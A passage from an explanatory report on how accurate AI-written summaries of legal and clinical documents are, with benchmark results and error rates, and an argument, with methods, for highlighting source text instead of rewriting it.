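The first summary says the opposite of what happened on appeal, and the second leaves out most of the reasons that a lawyer would need in a later case. These examples show that models can overlook such errors when they check a summary, but not how often models write them.

### AI tools compared with lawyers

*GAVEL* treats the expert's summary as correct, so it can't measure how often experts make mistakes. Vals AI, a company that tests AI products, instead had lawyers do the same tasks as the AI tools.

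According to LawNext's *Legal AI Tools Show Promise in First of Its Kind Benchmark* (2025), a group of law firms supplied more than 500 samples of legal work across seven tasks, including summarizing documents. Lawyers received the samples as ordinary client requests and did not know they were in a study. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025) adds that the lawyers came from Cognia, an outside provider of legal services. A program then compared each answer, with its author hidden, to a reference answer.

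All four AI tools scored higher than the lawyers on summarization. The lawyers scored 50.3% and Harvey scored 72.1%, with margins of error under four points, according to Vals AI's *Harvey Assistant* (2025). Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel scored highest, at 77.2%. The same lawyers outscored the tools at redlining (marking changes to a contract), so general carelessness probably doesn't explain their low summarization score.

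This result is a good reason not to assume that a summary is safe because a lawyer wrote it. But the 50.3% score measures how well the summaries met the criteria for a good answer, so it isn't an accuracy rate in the ordinary sense, and it doesn't separate missing points from false ones. A lawyer's short, correct summary could lose points for every expected detail it leaves out, while a tool's summary could include all of those details and still get a deadline wrong.

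The choice of tools may also have helped the AI side. Vendors decided which tasks to enter, and LawNext reports that LexisNexis withdrew from most of its tasks after the report was written. The company told Artificial Lawyer that a product upgrade had made the results outdated.

A fairer comparison would give people and programs the same instructions and word limit. Experts who didn't know who wrote each summary would then check every statement against the source and list what the summary left out. Neither *GAVEL* nor the Vals study did this for legal summaries, but medical researchers have come closer.

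### Errors in clinical notes

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a study that recruited 50 doctors to check notes GPT-4 had written from consultation transcripts. The study covered 450 notes from 18 experiments, most of which tested different prompts. Two doctors compared every sentence of each note with the transcript, and every sentence of the transcript with the note. A senior clinician settled their disagreements. The doctors called an error major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

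| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Sentences with an error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of hallucinations) | 286 (16.7% of omissions) |
| Errors per note | 0.42 | 3.8 |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

The rates of 1.47% and 3.45% are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of the note and the second is a share of the much longer transcript. The figures per note, which can be calculated from the totals, are a better guide. Major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one because omissions were so much more common, although, as Asgari and colleagues stress, a given hallucination was more likely to be major than a given omission.

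About 43% of the hallucinations were fabrications, and another 30% were denials of something relevant in the transcript. Major hallucinations were most common in the plan, the part of the note that sets out what colleagues and patients should do next.

The number of errors depended heavily on the prompt. With one structured prompt, GPT-4 produced four major hallucinations and 24 major omissions in 25 notes. A revised version, which asked for more detail and for every important negative finding, cut the major hallucinations to one and the major omissions to ten. In another experiment, GPT-4 first extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from the list, which produced 25 major hallucinations and 47 major omissions. The overall rate of 1.47% therefore averages good and bad set-ups.

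The best results may not carry over to real clinics, because the consultations were mostly mock ones and the researchers improved their prompts on a small set of transcripts. The researchers also all worked for Tortus AI, whose product had used the original prompts. But GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes with the same prompts.

### From errors per sentence to errors per document

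As the results for the Qwen2.5 models showed, a low error rate can still leave many summaries with an error. If a share *p* of sentences is wrong and errors are independent, a summary of *n* sentences has this chance of containing at least one:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Share of sentences that are wrong | 10 sentences | 40 sentences | 100 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 4% | 10% |
| 1% | 10% | 33% | 63% |
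| 2% | 18% | 55% | 87% |

If a model gets 1% of sentences wrong, about a third of its 40-sentence summaries will contain an error. A firm that summarized 300 contracts this way would have about 100 faulty summaries and would not know which ones they were. To keep 95% of such summaries free of errors, the model could get only about one sentence in 780 wrong.

The notes in the study by Asgari and colleagues averaged 29 sentences, and 1.47% of sentences contained a hallucination. At that rate, the formula predicts that 35% of notes contain a hallucination and 17% contain a major one.

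Errors are not fully independent, though, because a confusing consultation may lead to several mistakes in one note. The 191 hallucinated sentences would affect 42% of the notes if each was in a different note, but only about 11% if they came in groups of four.

When errors cluster in the same documents, fewer documents contain one, but the reduction isn't always large. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested programs that answer legal questions from retrieved texts. In one system built on GPT-5, 1.5% of claims about European data protection law lacked support, and answers averaged about 18 claims. If unsupported claims occurred independently, 24% of answers would contain at least one, and the researchers found that 20% did.

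In medicine, *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* examined summaries of 100 emergency visits. Of the GPT-4 summaries, 42% contained a hallucination, 47% omitted something clinically relevant, and only a third had no errors. The errors' potential for harm was low on average, but a doctor has to find an error before judging whether it is harmless.

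### Why medical error rates vary so much

Published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting such studies. The range is wide partly because one study counts sentences and another counts documents, but the rate also depends on the task. The checklist also cites a review of 30 studies, only one of which analyzed the risk to patients.

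In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each summarize 200 clinical trials for healthcare providers, for patients and for the organizations that pay for treatment, producing 1,800 summaries of 150 to 200 words. The models received part of each trial's public record and were told to add nothing to it. One person scored 51 of the summaries on a scale from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful).

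Unsupported claims scored worst, averaging 1.55. An average that low means at least 45% of outputs scored 1, even if none scored 3. Accuracy of numbers and other facts averaged 2.29, and the reporting of statistical significance and similar claims averaged 2.73.

These results look far worse than those for clinical notes, but the two studies tested different tasks. A clinical note records what two people said, while a summary for patients has to explain a technical record in plain language. A model might, for instance, explain how a drug works when the record only names it, which would break the instruction even if the explanation were correct.

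The human scores, which matter most, also came from only one person, and nobody checked them. An entailment model scored all 1,800 summaries, but its scores had almost no correlation with the human scores for unsupported claims (−0.06). Williams also added abstracts of published papers to the prompts, which raised the entailment score by 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. Since that score doesn't track unsupported claims, the increase isn't evidence that the summaries contained fewer of them.

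Smaller models can make serious mistakes even in a narrow task. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* tested summaries of reports on a procedure that removes blood clots from the brain's arteries. The models hallucinated in 23–25% of cases, and 45% of those hallucinations put the blood vessel on the wrong side.

The method of checking also affects the counts, especially for omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested whether language models could tell faulty clinical notes from correct versions of the same notes. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, eight versions of the judge scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the fault was added or altered content, but between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was an omission. A study that relies on such a judge will probably report too few omissions. Asgari and colleagues avoided this problem by having doctors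 go through the transcripts line by line.

### Do doctors write more accurate summaries?

Doctors' notes contain errors too. Asgari and colleagues cite an earlier study in which notes written by people averaged one error and four omissions, while notes by BART, the older summarizer, averaged 3.9 errors and 6.6 omissions. GPT-4's averages of 0.42 hallucinations and 3.8 omitted sentences look slightly better than the human figures, but the two studies may not have counted errors in the same way. In one of Asgari and colleagues' own experiments, notes that clinicians wrote from the transcripts contained slightly more hallucinations than the model's notes but fewer omissions.

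A later study, *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026), used 292 summaries that physicians at a Dutch hospital had written for real patients going home. GPT-4o wrote a second summary for each patient from the hospital's records. Eight clinicians rated the summaries without knowing which ones GPT-4o had written, and two of them read each pair.

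The two readers rated the versions about equally correct, but found the physicians' summaries more complete. Both readers trusted the physician's version in 95.5% of cases and GPT-4o's in 85.3%. As with the lawsuits, the model's summaries were shorter, averaging 124 words against the physicians' 204. Twenty of the model's summaries scored very low for completeness, most often because they left out the course of the illness or the treatment plan.

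The clinicians reported no hallucinations, but without the full patient records they could notice a statement that made no medical sense, not a plausible one that was untrue of the patient. Mehri and colleagues point out that family doctors often read discharge summaries without the full records too. The ratings are therefore realistic, but a family doctor could miss the same errors. In an earlier study, *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, the ratings favoured physicians, whose notes scored 4.90 out of 5 for correctness, compared with 4.52 for the model's.

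In practice, many hospitals would have a physician correct the model's draft, which could combine the strengths of both. Physicians did this in a hospital study of discharge summaries described by TechTarget. Frequent omissions remained the tool's biggest problem. More than 65% of the clinicians felt they had saved time, but the measured saving averaged 2.9 minutes per summary and was not significant.

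## Why highlight the source instead of rewriting it?

A program that highlights a contract marks passages in it but writes nothing. It can mark the wrong passage or miss an important one, but it can't change "may" to "must". Highlighted documents take longer to read than summaries, so highlighting is worth the extra time only where an unnoticed error would have serious consequences.

### The argument in steps

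Cho, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Better Highlighting*, proposed laying highlights over the original document, so that readers see each passage in context and don't come away with false conclusions. They considered this especially important for legislation, political speeches, public policies and social media. They make the case in a few sentences. Written out in full, with a condition about cost added, it goes like this:

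1. Every word the reader sees is the author's.
2. The program therefore asserts nothing new about the document.
3. The surrounding text stays in view, so a reader can restore what a highlighted passage leaves out.
4. The remaining errors are errors of selection, which leave the text intact.
5. Highlighting is therefore better where an unnoticed change of meaning costs more than the extra reading.

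An extractive summary uses only the author's words, but it removes them from the text that qualifies them. For example, "The Tenant may not sublet the premises" misstates the earlier lease clause if the exception for written consent is left out. If a program highlights those words in the lease instead, the reader can see the exception right after them.

Each step has limits. Readers can be sure that the words are the author's only if ordinary code, rather than a language model, puts the text on the screen. They may also assume that a highlighted passage matters more than the rest, so a highlight is a kind of claim even though the program adds no words. The surrounding text helps only readers who look at it, and only when the words missing from the highlight are nearby, so someone reading a highlighted promise on page 2 won't see an exception on page 40.

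Highlighting the wrong passages can also do harm. A tenant who overlooks an unhighlighted termination clause may lose as much as one who reads a wrong summary of it. But the clause is still in the document in its original wording, so the tenant or a colleague has a chance of finding it.

### How a program can choose phrases

Extractive summarizers usually select whole sentences, which often include details the reader doesn't need. Keywords are short but say little. Cho and colleagues wanted something in between, a phrase of about ten words that makes sense by itself. Their program works in five steps:

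1. It splits each sentence at the punctuation and lists the runs of five or more consecutive words as candidates.
2. It tests whether each candidate could stand as a sentence. XLNet, a pretrained language model, estimates how likely a full stop or comma is just before the phrase and just after it. The average of the two probabilities is the phrase's score.
3. It discards a candidate unless both probabilities are in the top quarter.
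4. It gives each remaining phrase a quality score for importance, based on its length, its position, its similarity to the whole document and the verdict of a classifier trained on news.
5. It chooses a set of phrases that are important but don't repeat each other.

One of their example sentences is about closed roads and cancelled flights. The phrase "winter storms hit during one of the year's busiest travel weeks" scores 0.646, while "of flights have been canceled as winter" scores 0.0019. The test isn't perfect, since "of the year's busiest travel weeks" scores 0.584 but is not a sentence.

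The classifier in step 4 relies on news writers' habit of putting the most important facts first. It learned to tell whether material belongs with an article's opening or its end. Contracts don't follow this pattern, and a limit on liability may come near the end, so the classifier would need new training examples.

#### Choosing a set without repetition

For step 5, Cho and colleagues use a determinantal point process, a way of assigning a probability to every possible set of phrases. It favours sets whose members are good individually and different from each other. The program builds a table of numbers *L*, with one row and one column per phrase:

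*L*ᵢⱼ = *q*ᵢ *S*ᵢⱼ *q*ⱼ

Here *q*ᵢ is the quality of phrase *i*, and *S*ᵢⱼ is the similarity of phrases *i* and *j*, which is 1 when a phrase is compared with itself. The probability of choosing a set *Y* is

*P*(*Y*) = det(*L*_Y) / det(*L* + *I*)

where *L*_Y contains only the rows and columns for the phrases in *Y*, and *I* is a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The denominator is the same for every set, so the set with the largest determinant det(*L*_Y) wins. For two phrases, the determinant is *L*₁₁*L*₂₂ − *L*₁₂².

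Suppose three phrases have quality scores of 2, 1.8 and 1.2. The first two have nearly the same meaning, with a similarity of 0.9, while the first and third have a similarity of 0.1.

| Set | Calculation | Determinant |
|---|---|---|
| First phrase alone | 2² | 4.00 |
| First and second | 4 × 3.24 − (2 × 0.9 × 1.8)² | 2.46 |
| First and third | 4 × 1.44 − (2 × 0.1 × 1.2)² | 5.70 |

The program chooses the first and third phrases, although the second is better than the third when judged alone. Highlighting the first and second together gives a worse result than highlighting only the first.

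Dropping repetitive sentences is sensible for news, where ten articles may report the same event. It's riskier in a contract, where a rule and its exception can use almost the same words. "The seller may end the contract" and "The seller may not end the contract in the first year" would score as similar on a measure based on shared words. A program that drops the second as a repetition would leave the exception unmarked.

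#### What the tests measured

Cho and colleagues tested their method on DUC-04 and TAC-11, two collections of news articles from summarization competitions. The task is to summarize ten articles in under 100 words. The table gives ROUGE scores against four human-written summaries. The "parse tree" version finds its phrases by analyzing the sentence's grammar instead of using XLNet.

| Method | Output | DUC-04: ROUGE-1 | DUC-04: ROUGE-2 | TAC-11: ROUGE-1 | TAC-11: ROUGE-2 |
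|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet phrases | Phrases from the source | 39.3 | 10.7 | 36.5 | 9.8 |
| Parse tree phrases | Phrases from the source | 39.2 | 10.3 | 37.2 | 10.0 |
| Earlier determinantal method with BERT | Sentences from the source | 39.1 | 10.2 | 38.6 | 11.1 |
| Pointer-generator | New sentences | 31.4 | 6.0 | 31.4 | 6.4 |

The XLNet phrases scored highest on DUC-04 by a very small margin, but scored below whole sentences on TAC-11. Both kinds of highlight scored well above the pointer-generator. That network is far weaker than current language models, so its low score is poor evidence of how well rewriting works today.

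Five people also rated how well each of 1,792 phrases could be understood on its own, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating was 2.80. The three phrases that XLNet scored highest in each sentence averaged 2.95, and 61% of these phrases had an average rating of 3 or more. Cho and colleagues call this a high degree of self-containedness, which seems generous for an average just below the middle of the scale.

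These tests measured salience (whether the phrases covered the main points) and self-containedness (whether they made sense on their own), not legal safety. They also used ROUGE to score the phrases as a separate summary. Nobody rated the phrases as highlights in the documents, so the tests didn't check whether seeing the surrounding text helps readers. Cho and colleagues left that experiment for future work because it needs a well-designed interface for reading all the articles.

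Favoring self-contained text can even make legal highlights less accurate. "The Tenant may not sublet the premises" reads like a complete sentence, so it would probably do well on the XLNet test. "Without the Landlord's prior written consent" contains the exception but doesn't read like a complete sentence.

### Selecting passages from legal documents

Researchers have built programs that select text from judgments, privacy policies and contracts. Most of these programs show the selected text separately instead of marking it in the source, but their results still show how well a program can choose passages.

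#### Judgments

*Legal Extractive Summarization of U.S. Court Opinions* (Bauer, Stammbach and colleagues, 2023) uses about 437,000 US court opinions in which people had marked the key passages for lawyers. An average opinion has 86 sentences, six of them marked. The paper's best program, MemSum, picks one sentence at a time, based on the sentence's neighbours, the whole opinion and the sentences already picked. It also determines when to stop.

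On opinions it had not seen, MemSum's ROUGE-1 score was 62.8, compared with 30.5 for taking the first ten sentences. ROUGE is more informative here than for rewritten summaries. The program and the human annotators both selected sentences from the same opinion, so a high score mostly means that they picked the same ones. ROUGE still can't show whether leaving out a sentence changes the meaning of the others.

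A US lawyer then compared MemSum's selections with the human ones for 14 Supreme Court cases, without knowing which was which. The lawyer found the human version slightly better in ten cases and MemSum's in two, and had no preference in the other two. One lawyer and 14 famous cases are a small sample, but the gap was never large.

MemSum reduced the majority opinion in *Dobbs v. Jackson*, the 2022 abortion case, from 915 sentences to eight. In one of the eight, "they" are governed by the same standard of review as other health and safety measures. The reader can tell that "they" means abortion laws only because MemSum also selected the sentence before. Another is the text of the Mississippi law at issue, but nothing in the extract identifies it as the law. Highlighting the same eight sentences in the opinion would solve both problems, and this is easy because MemSum's output records each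 sentence's position.

A program that selects sentences well from one type of document may do less well on another. On bills from the US Congress, MemSum's ROUGE-1 score was 32.6, while a method designed for bills reached 40.8. A higher automatic score also doesn't always mean a better summary. *Extractive Summarization of Legal Decisions using Multi-task Learning and Maximal Marginal Relevance* (2022) found that networks also trained to label the role of each sentence in the decision got higher automatic scores, but human evaluators preferred the summaries from networks without that training.

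#### Privacy policies

Website privacy policies are long, and most people want to know only a few things about them. The program in *Privacy Policy Question Answering Assistant* (2021) takes a user's question and rewrites it in the more formal language that policies use. It then scores each segment of the policy for relevance and informativeness, and shows the user the highest-scoring ones.

*Natural Language Processing of Privacy Policies* (2025), a survey of 103 papers, raises two objections to this approach. The result depends heavily on which questions people ask and how they phrase them, so important text may never appear. The selected text is also as hard to understand as the rest of the policy. The second objection applies to all highlighting. Highlighting "unreasonably withheld" doesn't help a tenant who doesn't know what the phrase means, so a rewritten explanation has an advantage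 here.

#### Contracts

*CUAD* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) is the main dataset for testing contract highlighting. Law students, supervised by experienced lawyers, marked over 13,000 clauses in 510 contracts. The clauses fall into 41 categories that lawyers look for, such as renewal terms and restrictions on transferring the contract. The marked text makes up about 10% of an average contract, so a lawyer with perfect highlights could skip most of the document.

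For each category, a program has to identify the first and last word of every relevant passage. The best network of 2021 could find 80% of these passages with a precision of 44%, highlighting about 1.3 irrelevant passages for every relevant one. When Hendrycks and colleagues set it to find 90%, precision fell to 17.8%, or between four and five irrelevant passages for every relevant one. A lawyer who wants to miss fewer clauses therefore has to read many more irrelevant highlights.

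An incomplete highlight can also count as correct. The scoring rule takes all the different words in the highlight and the lawyers' passage, and requires at least half of them to appear in both. Suppose the lawyers marked the whole sublet clause, which has 16 different words, and the program stopped at "consent", after 11 of them. The overlap is 11/16, or 69%, so the highlight counts as correct even though it leaves out the landlord's duty to be reasonable.

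*ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on the same contracts under a stricter rule, which required each answer to cover the whole marked passage. GPT-4.1 mini had the best F1, 0.644. It wrongly reported that there was no related clause in about 7% of cases where one existed, compared with 1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 31% for a compressed version of Qwen3 8B. The models date from mid-2025, so current ones may do better.

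Highlighting can return a lot of unnecessary text. *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD* (Tekin, 2026) tested an older network, tuned to miss as little as possible, on 102 of the contracts. The network found 82.2% of the passages that the lawyers had marked, but it returned 30,464 pieces of text, about 300 per contract, and only 20.3% of them matched a marked passage. When a contract had no clause of the kind in question, the network still returned text 45.4% of the time. Many of the pieces overlapped, so there would be less to read than the total suggests.

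### How to keep a language model from changing the words

Current language models can select passages for almost any question without special training. But if a model also types out the passages, it can change them. McCammon (2025) notes in *TimeStampEval* that models told to quote verbatim may still alter punctuation, expand abbreviations or change a few words. *When Copying Is Hard* (2026) describes copied passages that stop too early, run too long or lose their formatting.

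Models sometimes alter text they are asked to copy, and the rate varies by model. *Extracting Arguments, Not Just Classifying Them* (2026) had models reproduce essays while tagging the arguments in them. The alteration rate was 0.23% for GPT-2 and 7.2% for Llama 3, although most of Llama 3's cases were formatting failures rather than changed words. Even a rare change matters if it removes a "not", so a highlighting program should never display the model's copy.

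#### Asking for numbers instead of text

A program can number the lines or sentences of the source and prompt the model for only the numbers of the relevant ones. If the model returns "14, 15, 22", ordinary code marks those lines. *StrucSum* (2025) uses this format for extractive summaries.

In *Deterministic Quoting*, Yeung applies the same principle to medical information. The model chooses which section to quote, a conventional database supplies the text, and a coloured background separates the quote from the model's commentary. Willison (2024) points out that keeping the text away from the model is the only way to guarantee that the model hasn't changed it, but that the model may still choose a misleading quote.

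*SafeLLM* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2026) compared having a model answer questions about British clinical guidelines by choosing line numbers with having it copy the text directly. Choosing line numbers gave better answers with both large and small models, and preserved up to 95% of the medical terms in the reference answers. This may be partly because the researchers had built the reference answers in one of the three test sets by selecting lines. Asking the model for the smallest safe set of sentences reduced irrelevant text but caused systematic omissions. For a contract, some irrelevant lines are probably better than omissions.

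#### Checking quotes by exact matching

Line numbers are a crude unit when one sentence fills half a page. A model can instead return the words it wants to mark, as long as a program checks them:

1. The model returns a passage that it presents as a quote.
2. The program searches the source for exactly the same sequence of characters.
3. If it finds the sequence, it records where it starts and ends, and highlights the source there.
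4. If it doesn't, it rejects the quote and asks again or reports the failure.

Suppose the model returns "The Tenant must not sublet the premises", but the lease has "may not". The search for that sentence in the lease fails, so the reader never sees the altered version. When the search succeeds, the text on the screen is verbatim because it comes from the source. This guarantee doesn't depend on a threshold or human labels, because no detector has to judge the meaning.

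Highlighting guarantees only that the wording comes from the source. The highlight "The Tenant may not sublet the premises" also passes the check, because those words occur in the lease, even if the rest of the sentence adds an exception. A program can reduce this problem by extending each highlight to the end of the sentence.

A short quote such as "thirty days" may also appear in ten clauses. A search can't identify the right one, so the program should ask for a longer quote. Failed matches need attention too, because a rejected quote can leave an important clause unmarked. In the experiments in *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (Štulc and Drchal, 2026), a method that located the model's answers in the source by their context lost 8.5% of the passages.

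#### Making changes impossible

Štulc and Drchal's method prevents the model from changing the text. The model reproduces the whole source and inserts tags around the passages it selects. Before each token, a program blocks every option except the next characters of the source and a valid tag. For example, if "not" follows "The Tenant may" in the source, the model can write "not" or insert a tag, but it can't write "sublet".

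The output failed to reproduce the source in only 0.022% of 255,312 runs. Each time, a reasoning model had used up its token allowance or never finished its reasoning. Even the dataset with the longest texts had a median length of only 869 characters, so the tests don't show how the method performs on a contract. The model also has to write out the entire document, which is slow for a long one, and the program needs access to the model's raw scores.

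#### Choosing well is still difficult

Highlighting keeps the source's wording, so the quality of the highlights depends on which passages are chosen. *ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) compared programs that select passages from research papers in answer to a query. Researchers had marked any relevant passages in 100 excerpts, and 53 of the excerpts had none.

| Program | Precision | Recall | F1 | Excerpts left unmarked |
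|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network trained for this task | 65.4% | 45.4% | 53.6 | 60 |
| GLM-5, a language model | 44.5% | 53.8% | 48.7 | Not given |
| Mistral Small, asked for whole paragraphs | 34.2% | 73.0% | 46.6 | 35 |

Precision and recall here are calculated over words. The small network had the best F1 but missed more than half of the relevant words. Mistral Small found far more of them but also marked a lot of irrelevant text. In a contract, marking too much is usually less harmful than marking too little, since a reader can skip an unnecessary highlight but may never look at an unmarked clause. The test is small, and the researchers who marked the passages found it hard to decide which ones were relevant.

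Instructions can also direct the model to text that changes the meaning of a clause. *LegalHalluLens* (2026) prompts the model for every passage that bears on a clause, including exceptions, conditions, notice periods and cross-references such as "subject to". A model may not follow this instruction fully, but it would probably omit distant exceptions more often without it.

### When is the extra reading worth it?

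Suppose a firm has to review 200 contracts. With written summaries, each contract has a 2% chance of an unnoticed error. With highlights, a lawyer spends 20 extra minutes on each contract, at $300 an hour. For now, assume that highlighting leads to no unnoticed errors.

| | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Extra reading with highlights | 200 × ⅓ hour × $300 | $20,000 |
| Expected loss with summaries, at $50,000 an error | 200 × 0.02 × $50,000 | $200,000 |
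| Expected loss with summaries, at $500 an error | 200 × 0.02 × $500 | $2,000 |

If an error costs $50,000, highlighting saves the firm $180,000. But if an error costs $500, the firm would spend $20,000 to avoid a loss of $2,000. The two methods cost the same when an error costs $5,000, because the extra reading costs $100 per contract and $100 / 0.02 = $5,000.

In practice, highlighting leads to some errors too, because a reader may rely on a passage without its exception or overlook an unmarked clause. If *p*ₛ is the chance of an unnoticed error with a summary, *p*ₕ the chance with highlights, *C* the cost of an error and *R* the cost of the extra reading per contract, highlighting is cheaper when

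(*p*ₛ − *p*ₕ) × *C* > *R*

If each error costs $50,000, highlighting is cheaper for the firm as long as its error rate is more than 0.2 percentage points lower than that of summaries, which means below 1.8%. At an error rate of 0.5%, highlighting would cost $70,000, including the reading, compared with $200,000 for summaries.

Reading can also cost more. Hendrycks and colleagues give typical rates of $500 to $900 an hour for lawyers at large US firms. At $900, the extra reading costs $60,000. Under the original assumption of no errors with highlights, it would be worth paying for only if an error cost more than $15,000. A poor highlighter also adds time. If a lawyer spent ten seconds on each of the roughly 300 pieces of text that Tekin's network returned per contract, each review would take 50 minutes instead of 20.

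The chance of an unnoticed error is the hardest number to obtain. Published error rates count all mistakes in summaries, including those that readers catch and those that make no difference. A firm could have lawyers check a sample of its summaries against the contracts, but an error that occurs in 2% of summaries would appear only about once in every 50 checked. A firm that could not absorb a single $50,000 loss might choose highlighting even if summaries had the same expected cost, much as people buy insurance.

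## How can highlighted text still mislead?

Highlighting keeps the author's words, but a reader who looks only at the highlighted words can still form a false belief. The unmarked text corrects this only if it is nearby and the reader reads it.

### Copied sentences that mislead

*Extractive is not Faithful* (Zhang, Wan and Bansal, 2022) tested whether a summary made entirely of copied text is always faithful. Sixteen extractive systems each summarized the same 100 CNN/Daily Mail articles by copying whole sentences or parts of sentences and keeping them in their original order. Two annotators compared each summary with its article and found at least one of five problems in 484 of the 1,600 summaries (30.3%).

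Most of the examples below come from an article about Mount Everest. It begins by reporting that most climbers fail to reach the top, then continues, "But they do leave their trash. Thousands of pounds of it." A sentence beginning "That's why" then reports that a team from the Indian army plans to climb the mountain and collect some of the waste.

| Problem | Example | Summaries affected |
|---|---|---|
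| Incorrect coreference: a word like "that" or "she" points to the wrong thing | The summary drops the trash, so "That's why" seems to refer to the climbers' failure to reach the top | 3.9% |
| Incomplete coreference: the word points to nothing, or could point to several things | The summary opens with "That's why" | 15.4% |
| Incorrect discourse: two pieces of text seem to be connected but aren't | "More than 200 climbers have died" runs straight into "to clean up the trash" | 1.1% |
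| Incomplete discourse: a piece of text has lost the part it needs | The summary opens with "But they do leave their trash" | 10.7% |
| Other misleading selection | Readers of a summary about a steak-eating contest could think that football players and wrestlers won it | 4.9% |

The shares add up to more than 30.3% because some summaries have several problems.

The total is similar to the error rates reported for rewritten summaries, but the studies counted different things. Zhang and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found about 30% and 42% of abstractive summaries of CNN/Daily Mail articles unfaithful. Only incorrect coreference and incorrect discourse make an extract imply something that the article doesn't support, and these affected at most 81 of the 1,600 summaries, or 5%. A summary that opens with "That's why" is confusing, but the confusion gives the reader a reason to open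 the article.

The system that copied the first three sentences of each article had the fewest problems. The two systems with the most problems could see the reference summary and chose the text that matched it best, often from the middle of the article. This suggests that highlighting could mislead readers of contracts, where the passages they need can be anywhere.

Existing detectors were poor at finding these problems, because the source fully supports each copied sentence. FactCC's scores correlated with the human judgements at only 0.11, and QuestEval's at 0.17. Zhang and colleagues built a detector for extracts, ExtEval, which reached 0.54. It checks, for example, whether a pronoun refers to the same thing in the summary as in the article, and whether the summary includes a sentence that begins with "but" while leaving out the sentence before it. For misleading selection, however, the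 highest correlation of any method was 0.14.

### What changes when the text stays in place

Highlighting the same passages in the article would remove most of these problems for readers who also look at the surrounding text. The sentences about trash come right before "That's why", so readers could see the reason it refers to. The two halves of the false statement about 200 deaths would be in separate sentences, with the real cause of the deaths next to the first half.

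Misleading selection is harder to fix. If a program highlights the mention of the football players and wrestlers, readers may still think the athletes won unless they read enough of the rest of the text to learn otherwise.

These results give a rough range for highlighting. The share of affected summaries could fall from 30.3% to 4.9% if readers always looked at the surrounding text, but it would stay at 30.3% if they read only the marked text, because they would in effect be reading an extractive summary. The 4.9% figure may be too low, since it includes only summaries that both annotators found misleading. Adding those that only one annotator found misleading raises it to 9.3%. Zhang and colleagues did not test highlights, and news articles contain fewer conditions and exceptions than contracts do.

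### Highlighting half a clause

The earlier lease clause bans subletting without the landlord's written consent. If a program highlights only "sublet the premises" or only "The Tenant may not sublet the premises", it leaves out the consent condition, which determines whether the tenant may sublet.

The second highlight, the ban, is probably more dangerous because it looks complete. "Sublet the premises" is obviously a fragment, so the reader has to look at the rest of the clause to understand it. As programs get better at choosing the self-contained phrases that Cho and colleagues aim for, readers have less reason to check the context that is supposed to protect them.

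*LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 types of error made by legal AI agents, which are language models that look up and apply the law in several steps. One type is "out-of-context quoting", in which the agent quotes part of a legal provision but leaves out words that limit it. In the paper's example, an agent states that a loan contract is formed when the lender provides the loan, but omits "between natural persons". Someone could then wrongly apply the rule to a bank loan.

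A separate type of error, "exception omission", occurs when the agent leaves out an exception that decides the outcome. For example, it may discuss liability for breach of contract without mentioning that an event outside the parties' control may excuse the breach. Zhou and colleagues tested agents on Chinese law, not highlighting programs, so their work gives examples of these errors but does not measure how often highlights would cause them.

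### An exception twenty pages away

Extending the highlight to the end of the sentence solves the problem in the sublet clause, but it doesn't help when the missing words are elsewhere. Suppose the clause is on page 4 of the lease, and page 24 contains these two provisions:

- "'Sublet' includes allowing any other person to occupy the premises for more than 14 days."
- "The Tenant may share the premises with a company in the same group on written notice to the Landlord."

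A tenant who reads every word on page 4 could still break the lease by letting a friend stay for a month, and a company could wait weeks for a consent it doesn't need. Neither can find the mistake by reading the text around the highlight.

A program can find some distant provisions by searching for definitions and cross-references. The definition of "sublet" would be easy to find because it repeats the word. The provision on sharing would be harder to find because it uses different words and doesn't refer to the sublet clause.

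Even if the program highlights both provisions, highlighting alone doesn't show the reader that the text on page 24 changes the meaning of page 4. The program could display the passages side by side in their original wording, but it would first have to identify the connection, which is hard for language models when the passages are far apart.

### Do people read the unmarked text?

Gu, Arawjo and colleagues (2024), in *An AI-Resilient Text Rendering Technique for Reading and Skimming Documents*, tested a close relative of highlighting that turns less important words grey instead of marking the important ones. Their program works on one paragraph at a time:

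1. It asks GPT-4 eight times to delete words that add little to the meaning, without adding or changing any.
2. Ordinary code restores the original wording wherever GPT-4 changed it.
3. The program picks the best of the eight shortened versions, based partly on grammar and closeness to the original meaning.
4. It repeats the process on that version until GPT-4 stops deleting words.

The words that GPT-4 deleted first appear in the lightest grey, but they remain legible. The darkest words form grammatical sentences by themselves.

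In the main experiment, 18 people each read three exam passages of about 450 words and answered four questions on each. One passage was in plain text, one used the new method, and one used a simpler method that greyed out common words. Readers averaged 8 minutes 7 seconds with the new method, against 9 minutes 15 seconds with plain text, and scored significantly higher. With the simpler method they averaged 9 minutes 30 seconds and scored significantly lower than with plain text. Both methods greyed out a similar share of the words, so the difference came from which words those were.

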